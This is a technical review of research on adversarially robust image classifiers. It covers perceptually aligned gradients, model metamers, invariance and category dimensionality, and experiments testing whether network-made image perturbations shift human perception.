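Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any altered images, and then measured their robustness. Their loss was

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

where g(x, c) is a target direction, chosen to make x look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly along the target, and λ sets how much this counts. The size of the gradient does not enter the added term.

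Nobody knows the right target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the input image x towards a representative r of class c, which makes the target direction g = r − x. The representative was an arbitrary image from the class, the average of all its images, or the image in the class that is closest to x. The fourth substitute came from a diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each substitute and tested each network with AutoAttack.

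| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

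All four targets gave substantial robustness but reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. With a vision transformer, however, the diffusion targets did better than ℓ2 adversarial training, with 85.75% clean accuracy and 61.02% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, compared with 72.81% and 42.99%. They also did better than adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. Raising λ made the network more robust and made the altered images look more like the target class.

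Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients make a network robust. The results for the three simple targets suggest a further explanation that does not involve perception. If the gradient of a score points straight at r from everywhere, the score depends only on the distance between x and r. For example, the gradient of −½‖x − r‖² is r − x. Training with these targets therefore pushes the network towards comparing each image with a template for each class. An adversary can do little to change such a comparison, because a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 can alter a distance by at most 0.5. The directions are crude. Moving a frog towards one arbitrary photograph of a truck produces something like a double exposure, yet this target gave 46.63% robust accuracy.

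An experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a Swin-B to align its gradients for likely classes with the edges in each photograph. The edges are the same for every class, so this target contains no information about what would make the image look more like a cat or a truck. The network still reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its gradients correlated with edges slightly more strongly than those of the adversarially trained network (0.61 against 0.56), even though the adversarially trained network was far more robust.

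Training for aligned gradients gives some robustness, and all the common methods of robust training produce aligned gradients, but neither property guarantees the other. The network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1 level had aligned gradients but almost no robustness at the usual bound. Conversely, a classifier that uses only the average colour of a photograph resists small changes, but following its gradient for "airplane" just makes the whole picture bluer.

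### Changes on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues explain why robust training usually produces aligned gradients. Their argument uses the manifold of realistic images and combines two proofs with two hypotheses.

They begin with geometry. At any realistic image, a gradient has a part that runs along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Suppose the part along the manifold has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 4. The perpendicular part then makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this share also describes the network's response to noise. If u is very small random noise and u_off is its perpendicular part, then

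E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

A network has off-manifold robustness if this ratio is small, meaning its output changes much less when noise moves the image off the manifold than when noise moves it along the manifold. The equation implies that the gradient of such a network lies almost along the manifold. If training shrinks the perpendicular part in the example from 4 to 1, the share falls from 64% to 10%.

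The best possible classifier has gradients of this kind. Such a classifier, called Bayes-optimal, knows exactly how probable each image is within each class, and its gradient is

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − Σ over classes j of p(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j)

Each term on the right is a direction that makes x more probable as an image of some class, so the terms and their sum all run along the manifold. Any part of the image that is unrelated to the class contributes equally to every term and cancels. For example, if the task is to tell cats from dogs and the backgrounds are the same for both, the gradient is zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues call what remains the signal manifold. They note that with many varied classes, the background may help to predict the class, in which case nothing cancels.

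The next hypothesis is that robust training gives real networks off-manifold robustness. The training penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, but some changes along the manifold turn one class into another, so a network that was insensitive to them would lose accuracy. Realistic images do not differ in directions perpendicular to the manifold, so the network can reduce its sensitivity there without losing accuracy.

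Srinivas and colleagues connect this geometry to perception by hypothesising that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on the signal manifold. Their proofs neither support nor contradict this hypothesis, because they contain no assumptions about human vision.

### Three regimes of robustness

To test the hypotheses, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers (128 here, instead of 3,072) and reconstructs it. They then added random noise along the estimated manifold or perpendicular to it and measured how much the networks' outputs changed. As the strength of robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

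- Under weak robustness, the network is accurate but still more sensitive to perpendicular changes than to changes along the manifold. Its gradients look like noise.
- Under Bayes-aligned robustness, perpendicular sensitivity has fallen while sensitivity along the manifold has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients look most meaningful.
- Under excessive robustness, the network also ignores changes along the manifold. Its accuracy drops steeply, and its gradients become less meaningful again.

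The regimes may explain why Aggarwal and colleagues found aligned gradients at bounds that barely reduced accuracy. A small bound may be enough to remove most of the perpendicular sensitivity. The regimes also imply that making a network more robust can make its gradients less aligned.

To judge how meaningful the gradients were, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the score that diffusion models use. The score, ∇ log p(x), is the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a realistic image. A diffusion model estimates it with a denoiser D, which takes a noisy image and predicts the clean one:

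∇ log p(x) ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

The model generates an image by starting from noise and repeatedly moving in this direction. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's ideal gradient is the difference between two scores, one for images of class c and one for images in general:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

Ganz and colleagues used this difference as their diffusion target. It also helps explain how a classifier can generate images, since a well-aligned gradient contains part of what a diffusion model learns. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when a robust classifier guides it than when a standard one does.

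Srinivas and colleagues measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, which compares AlexNet's responses to two images. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the middle regime and then fell. Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used the score for images in general and the sum of the gradients for all ten classes, so a high value means that the gradients resemble a direction towards realistic images, but doesn't show that the gradient for "cat" leads to a cat. They found the same pattern with the score for a single class.

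### What a test with people would need

Hardly any of this evidence includes a measurement of human perception. Tsipras, Santurkar, Kaur, Aggarwal and their colleagues judged pictures by eye, although some of them chose the images and target classes at random, which limits selective reporting. The numerical measures are proxies for human perception. Edge correlation ignores the target class, and the Inception Score and LPIPS both depend on standard networks. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity between photographs fairly well, but this may not hold for pictures of gradients.

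A deeper problem with comparing a gradient to a reference direction is that the gradient may differ greatly from the reference and still be meaningful to people. Ganz and colleagues point out that there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a given class. For example, one can turn a dog into a cat by changing its ears, its muzzle or its fur.

The gradient of a class score is also partly arbitrary. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper argues that adversarial training prevents such manipulation because its attacks depend on the gradients. But the attacks use the loss,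 which depends only on the probabilities, so adversarial training does not rule out this example. Comparisons between networks are safer with gradients of the log-probability, which this manipulation cannot change.

A direct test would show people the altered images and ask what they see. Later experiments have done this with small changes made using robust networks and found that the changes affected human judgments. To test gradient alignment specifically, researchers would choose photographs and target classes at random and move each photograph the same ℓ2 distance along the gradients of several networks. Participants would see two versions of a photograph, without knowing which network produced which, and choose the one that looks more like the target class. Participants who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The test would need no reference direction, because any direction that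 made the photograph look more like the target class would count.

The second version in each pair should be a control. It could be the same photograph moved along the gradient for a different class, which would show whether the change is specific to the target class or just sharpens the picture. It could also be the photograph moved along a scrambled gradient with the same amount of fine and coarse detail. The distances should start small, because a gradient only describes the area very close to an image, and a picture made in hundreds of steps also depends on the seed and the bound. Several people should judge each pair so that researchers can estimate a noise ceiling. The comparison would be fairest between networks with similar clean accuracy, because a more accurate network might have more meaningful gradients for reasons unrelated to robustness.

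## Which images a network treats as the same

A gradient shows which small change to an image would affect a network most. Many other changes, some of them large, hardly affect the network at all. A network is invariant to a change if its response stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe a network's invariances as sets of images. If F(x) is the response to an image x, the network treats as the same all the images in

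{ x* : F(x*) = F(x) }

A network can treat images as the same by giving them the same final label, the same scores for all the classes or the same activations in one layer. Fewer images share a layer's activations than share a label. Images with the same activations in a layer also get the same scores and label, because the later layers compute everything from that layer.

People have invariances too. They recognise a cat from the front or the side, in sun or in shade. A network resembles people in this sense if the images it treats as the same also look like the same thing to people.

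### How invariance differs from robustness

Robustness tests detect cases where a network is sensitive to changes that don't affect people. In an invariance test, researchers take images that produce the same response in the network and check whether people see the same thing in them. If people see different things, the network shows excessive invariance, meaning that it doesn't respond to differences that people notice.

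A network can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, as the classifier that uses only a photograph's average colour does. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore more changes, and it is not obvious why this should also make the network respond to differences it used to ignore.

Standard networks already ignore some large differences between images. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with a network that can run backwards because it turns each image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so each list corresponds to exactly one image. A thousand of the numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same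 probabilities for all thousand classes as the first.

This network was about as accurate as common designs (29.5% error, against 30.4% for a ResNet-18). A gradient search also found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which does not encourage a network to use everything in an image that bears on the image's class.

### Bounds large enough to change the label

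Robust training can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider the smallest change that would lead people to give an image x a different label from its original label y:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give x + Δ a label other than y }

If the training bound is larger than ε*, the network learns to keep the old label on images that people would relabel. If the bound is smaller, the network may stay sensitive to larger changes that people ignore. No bound avoids both problems, because the size of a change poorly predicts its effect on people. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A better measure of distance would help, but finding one that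 always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself.

The experiments used the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within an ℓ∞ bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a bound of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%.

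The next step was to check how often networks gave the same new label as people. The figures below cover only the program's successful attacks, which were 21 digits at a bound of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

| Network | Agreement with people, bound of 0.3 | Agreement with people, bound of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS (another robust design) | 0% | 8% |

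All the robust networks agreed with people less often than the standard one did. The samples are small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend in a wider comparison of networks trained at a range of bounds up to 0.4. Larger bounds gave lower agreement, and even networks trained at bounds below 0.1 agreed with people less often than a standard network. Robustness disappears a little above the training bound, but the excessive invariance extended well beyond it. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than undefended ones to attacks that exploit this invariance.

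A proof of robustness does not prevent the problem. One digit classifier came with a proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the bound alters the correct label.

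A classifier can score well on the MNIST test set without using the features people look at, because the set contains only tidy, centred digits and no ambiguous shapes that fall between two digits. Even features that are very hard to alter can predict the label without matching what people look at. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made such features less useful and raised agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation bounds still agreed with people less than a standard network did.

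The usual bounds for photographs are much smaller than 0.4, so the effect should be weaker there. Bartoldson and colleagues still found that attacks at 8/255 made about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid. Tramèr and colleagues warn that networks trained at 32/255 on CIFAR-10 may already be too invariant.

### How researchers make model metamers

The digit experiment concerns images close to the original. Further away, robust training has the opposite effect. Engstrom and colleagues took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for the change δ that minimises

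‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

where R is the activations in the network's last hidden layer. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image often still looked like the source, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With a robust one, it came to look like the target.

They then limited how far the image could move from the source. A standard network's activations could match the target's after a small change, but a robust network's could match only when the limit was much larger than the training bound. This suggests why the results look so different. In a standard network, changes that people barely see are enough to match the activations, so the search ends there. In a robust network, small changes have little effect on the activations, so the search has to make large ones, and it follows gradients that tend to look meaningful to people.

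Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, turned the idea into an experiment with human participants. In the study of vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image or sound that is different from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made each one as follows:

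1. They recorded the activations A that a natural image produced at the chosen stage.
2. They started a new image as random noise, so that it would not favour any kind of object.
3. They changed its pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the new image's activations. The network's weights stayed fixed. The search took 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000.
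4. They kept the image only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired natural images did, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

Early stages keep most of the detail in an image, so their metamers look like the original. Later stages discard more, and their metamers can look very different.

Participants had to recognise what a metamer showed, but it did not have to look identical to the original. A network trained only to name objects would fail that stricter test even if it shared every invariance that matters for naming, because people can notice many differences that are irrelevant to naming an object. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. There were 400 original images, and each participant saw only one version of each. Guessing would score 6.25%, and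 people recognised at least about 89% of the natural images.

### What people recognised

For all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger image sets, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages. Most late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. Networks that learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same photograph, gave similar results.

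Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape. People found these two networks' metamers as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks. A network can therefore give more human-like answers when shape and texture conflict and still be insensitive to much of what people see.

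People recognised the late-stage metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly more often than those of standard networks with the same designs. Training on random changes of the same size had no comparable benefit. But the late-stage metamers of every robust network were still harder to recognise than natural images, and the 16-way choice overstates how recognisable they were, because people can often pick the right category from a badly distorted picture.

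Smoothness only partly explains why a robust network's metamers are easier to recognise. When the researchers penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels during the search, a standard network's metamers became easier to recognise, but not as easy as a robust network's.

The results were similar in hearing. Participants listened to two-second clips of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 options. The late-stage metamers of two standard speech networks sounded like noise. Adversarial training on the sound wave improved recognition in four of five cases. These networks first convert sound into a cochleagram, which imitates the inner ear by showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. Training with adversarial changes to the cochleagram helped more than training with changes to the sound wave, so the effect depends on where in the processing the attack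 takes place. Random changes again did not match this benefit.

### Whether more robustness gives more recognisable metamers

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers was 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, which varied widely in both robustness and recognisability, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

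A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is stronger evidence that one of the two properties can change without the other. Both versions were more robust than the original, by about the same amount.

- LowpassAlexNet blurs its signals slightly before reducing their resolution. Many networks skip this step, which lets fine patterns pass for something else. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white and the network keeps every second value, the row becomes indistinguishable from solid black. Blurring first would turn it grey.
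- VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, and its training adds random noise to their output.

People recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers from intermediate stages much more often than VOneAlexNet's, but the difference was small for metamers from the last stages. Blurring removes one specific way a network can confuse images that look different to people, whereas a network can become robust to small changes through mechanisms that leave such confusions in place.

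Robustness to unusual or corrupted images did not predict metamer recognisability either. Feather and colleagues scored networks on images such as line drawings and silhouettes, and on corrupted photographs. The correlations with metamer recognition were −0.17 and −0.16, neither significant.

### Invariances that belong to one network

The noise-like metamers could reflect what any system has to ignore to recognise objects, or the quirks of a single network. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did.

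Much of the mismatch with people therefore consists of invariances specific to one network, and adversarial training appears to remove some of them. Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share. Nobody can test this, because making a person's metamers would require access to that person's brain activity and wiring. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system does not need so many unshared invariances, because simple changes to a network substantially reduced the ones specific to it.

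Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, removed private invariances in a different way, by searching for images that match the original in several networks at once, working on each network in turn. A match in all of them cannot depend on the quirks of just one. Other networks recognised an average of 41.9% of the late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

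The results also depended on the kind of network. Groups of convolutional networks, standard or robust, produced recognisable late-stage metamers, but standard vision transformers did not. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

The experiment used other networks in place of human participants, which is an imperfect substitution. Those networks recognised only 47.7% of the early-stage metamers, although these usually look much like the original image. The gain also reflects what the networks have in common, since each network still has all the invariances it had on its own.

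### How the search affects the result

Many images can match the same activations, and the search finds only some of them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* shows how much this matters. The researchers started from noise and minimised

‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λ · R(x)

where x_t is the original image, g is the activations in the last hidden layer and R is an optional extra term. They tried no extra term, one that favours smooth and natural-looking images, and one that favours images as different as possible from the original. The last search looks for a kind of controversial stimulus, on which the network and a person disagree.

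A match counted as human-like if it looked more like the original than the noise the search started from. To score many networks, the researchers used LPIPS, the network-based measure of image similarity, instead of human judges. The table gives the percentage of human-like matches for CIFAR-10 networks trained either normally or adversarially with an ℓ2 bound of 1.

| Network | Robust accuracy | No extra term | Favouring natural images | Favouring different images |
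|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, adversarial | 52.86% | 82.75% | 86.25% | 1.33% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 50.92% | 63.25% | 79.00% | 0.33% |
| Inception-v3, adversarial | 51.02% | 23.25% | 64.75% | 3.00% |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 48.36% | 0.25% | 41.41% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.09% | 1.33% |

Depending on the extra term, the same network can look well matched to people or hardly matched at all. This explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the late layers of standard networks have human-like invariances. Some added terms that made their images look natural, which partly hides what the network ignores. The search without an extra term gives the fairest comparison between networks, but it finds only the kinds of images that a search from noise tends to reach. The last column suggests that even robust networks treat some very different-looking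 images as the same.

That column is the least certain, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored the results. The researchers surveyed people only about images made without an extra term. People ranked the networks much as LPIPS did but judged more of the matches to be closer to the original. For the robust VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.8% for people and 4% for LPIPS. For a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they were 99.5% and 53.6%. This test is easier to pass than a recognition test, because an image can look more like a dog than like pure noise without being recognisable as a dog.

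The four robust CIFAR-10 networks have similar robust accuracy, but their scores without an extra term range from almost zero to 83%. This supports Feather and colleagues' finding that robustness does not determine invariance. Network design clearly matters, but no simple rule explains how, since a robust VGG-16 did as well as the ResNets on ImageNet. The training task also matters, because a network trained on unlabelled images with adversarial changes scored higher for part of its training than the best robust network trained with labels.

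### Metamers in the corner of the eye

A robust network's metamers look distorted when viewed directly. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether they could pass for the original images in peripheral vision, where people see less detail. According to one theory, the visual system summarises the texture of each region in the periphery instead of recording exactly where everything is.

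Researchers made one set of images matched to a standard ResNet-50, another matched to a robust ResNet-50, and a third, called texforms, using a model of peripheral vision. Twelve people kept their eyes on a central point while images appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from it. In one task, they saw three images one after another and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

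People could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance from the centre. For the robust network's images, accuracy fell as the distance grew and came close to chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. The curve for texforms was similar. Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture some aspects of peripheral vision, and they suggest that learning to recognise objects seen in the periphery may help make human vision robust.

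The experiment shows that people become unable to see the difference, which is a stricter criterion than recognition. The experiment is weaker evidence that the robust network and peripheral vision work alike. The standard network's images do not resemble the originals, so they would stand out anywhere in the visual field. The researchers also set the texforms' average distortion to match that of the robust network's images, which makes similar curves more likely. Any distortion that keeps a picture's coarse layout might become invisible far from the centre of gaze. A useful control would be equally distorted images that do not imitate peripheral vision, such as blurred ones.

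### The size of a network's categories

Metamers are matched to one image at a time. Salvatore and colleagues studied everything that a network confidently puts in a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

As samples, they used the images that their search from random noise had produced, and they measured in how many directions these images spread out. The participation ratio is

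d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio (maximum 3,072) |
|---|---|
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 |
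| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Natural photographs | about 10 |

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where samples from a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. CLIP, which matches pictures to text, had a ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

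Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore argue that a standard network, whose cat region has more dimensions than the human one, must accept exponentially more images as cats than people do. They conclude that this region fills so much of the space of images that every picture of something else lies close to it, which would explain adversarial examples.

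The participation ratio cannot support the claim about volume, because it measures how evenly the samples vary across directions, not how much they vary. A cube in which each of the 3,072 values varies by only 0.01 has the maximum ratio, but its volume is 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ of the whole space. The ten regions of a standard network also cannot each fill most of the space. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the regions do not overlap and occupy at most a tenth of the space on average.

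The participation ratio also depends on where the search starts. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples for each estimate, and a million images of pure random noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore mainly reflect how little the search had to change the noise before a standard network was confident.

That result is still important and bears on adversarial examples more directly than volume does. A small region can still have some part close to almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues measured the distance from random noise to each region. It was near zero for the regions with the highest ratios and large for those with the lowest. Distances from natural photographs followed the same pattern.

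A calculation of the distance from a random point to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space shows how dimension could be the cause. The average squared distance is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. In the example given, it fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The calculation illustrates the idea but does not account for real attacks, since a change of 8/255 to every value has a squared size of only about 3. The (D − d)/6 term is also nearly the same for 250 dimensions (470) as for 10 (510), so it doesn't explain why the most robust networks are still so much easier to fool than people.

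Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the figure of 10 describes photographs, not human judgments. People also recognise cats in noisy pictures, drawings and photographs with strange colours, none of which are in CIFAR-10. The photographs that a standard network confidently labels "cat" would also have a ratio of about 10, since they are mostly the same photographs. The table therefore compares photographs with images that a search made for a network.

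The samples themselves are better evidence of a mismatch. Those from standard networks look like noise, and few people would give them a label such as "cat". In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognisable deer, dog and horse came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios (80, 133 and 140). Salvatore and colleagues judged these pictures by eye. Feather and colleagues' recognition task would measure how often people agree with the network about such samples, without estimating the dimension or volume of a human category.

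## Which small changes alter what is seen

Metamers can reveal differences that people notice and a network ignores. An observer is sensitive to a small change if it alters the observer's answer. Sensitivity tests start with the changes that a network responds to most.

PGD finds such changes for a network by computing gradients, which nobody can do for a person's visual system. Researchers therefore use networks to make the changes, then test whether the changed images also alter people's answers. The results give only a lower limit on human sensitivity, because people may respond strongly to other changes that this method would never produce. For a fair comparison, researchers also test the changes on a second network that, like people, was not used to make them.

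### Perturbations from standard networks

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once to find image changes that were likely to fool people too. They placed a layer in front of some of the networks that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The images came from three pairs of classes, which were dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each attack changed an image's pixel values by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual bound for ImageNet, to push it towards the other class in its pair.

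Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between the two categories. For comparison, they also saw images with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size and texture but misaligns it with the picture. On two networks not used to make the attacks, the upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers, while the upright ones succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

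People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase.

A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding part of the object. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues included trials with no correct answer. They might perturb a picture of an airplane towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. In all three groups, people chose the category the attack aimed for more than half the time, which poorer image quality alone would not explain.

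Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original object. They suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which take time to act, might protect people, or that people might be just as vulnerable to other attacks that cannot be found using networks without feedback. When Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to tell the perturbed cats from the dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledge that perturbations this large may hide some of what people need to see.

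### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they wanted. Each trial showed two altered versions of the same photograph. In Experiment 4, for example, one version of an omelette might have a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". People chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the one that looked more like a truck in others. Both versions showed the same omelette, so only the perturbations could guide the choice.

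Across the four bounds, the 389 participants chose the version that the networks favoured on 55% to 57% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At 2 levels, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

The experiment was large enough to detect such a small effect. Each person judged 96 pairs, so if the pairs were split equally among the bounds, participants made about 9,300 choices at the bound of 2 levels. With that many guesses, the standard error of a percentage is about half a percentage point.

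In a simple model, the perturbation decides the answer on a share q of the trials and the observer guesses on the rest. The observer then picks the favoured version on a share 0.5 + q/2 of all trials. A result of 52% means that q is 4%, while 85.3% means that q is about 71%.

The experiment shows that the perturbations shift people's responses in the same direction as networks' responses, but far more weakly. In a separate task, participants made few errors naming the object in a single altered image, even at 16 levels, so the experiment does not show that the perturbations fool people. The paired design reveals the effect by removing the influence of the original object, which normally determines people's answers. In a network, the perturbation outweighs the evidence for that object.

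Two controls support this reading. Experiment 2 compared versions of a photograph altered to look more or less like its own class, and Experiment 3 compared a perturbation with its mirror image. Both found a bias in the predicted direction. In Experiment 4, people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed. Sharpening or blurring would not explain that change, though it might explain the result of Experiment 2.

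Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together instead of just one, and required the perturbation to work after random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The resulting patterns are less likely to come from the quirks of one network, so they may be more visible to people.

The kind of network also affected people's choices. In a fifth experiment, people compared perturbations from vision transformers with perturbations from convolutional networks, both at 16 levels and aimed at the same class. They chose the transformers' perturbations as the better examples of the class about 60% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

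### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations from robust networks can change what people report seeing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared four ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. They used the networks to alter photographs, then showed these to 119 people recruited online, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

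The changes had an ℓ2 size of up to 30. Spread equally over every value in a 224-pixel image, a change of 30 moves each value by about 20 levels. This is large for security research, which Gaziv and colleagues note typically uses ℓ2 bounds of 3 or less. But it is small compared with the differences between natural images, which have a median distance of about 132 according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The supplement also shows that random changes begin to affect human recognition only at a size of about 30.

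Some attacks were designed only to move the network's answer away from the original category. At a size of 30, such changes generated using the network trained at a bound of 3 stopped people from reporting the original category in about 90% of cases. Changes of the same size generated using the standard network had little effect.

Other attacks were designed to shift an image into a particular category, such as from dog to frog. When changes of size 30 were made using the networks trained at bounds of 3 and 10, people chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine options. The standard network's changes had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the intended category within the same limit. The method also worked on photographs collected from the internet and social media (55%).

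Of the networks trained at bounds of 1, 3 and 10, the one trained at 3 was the most effective at steering people. The one trained at 1 was much less effective, and the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger changes. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients look most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness.

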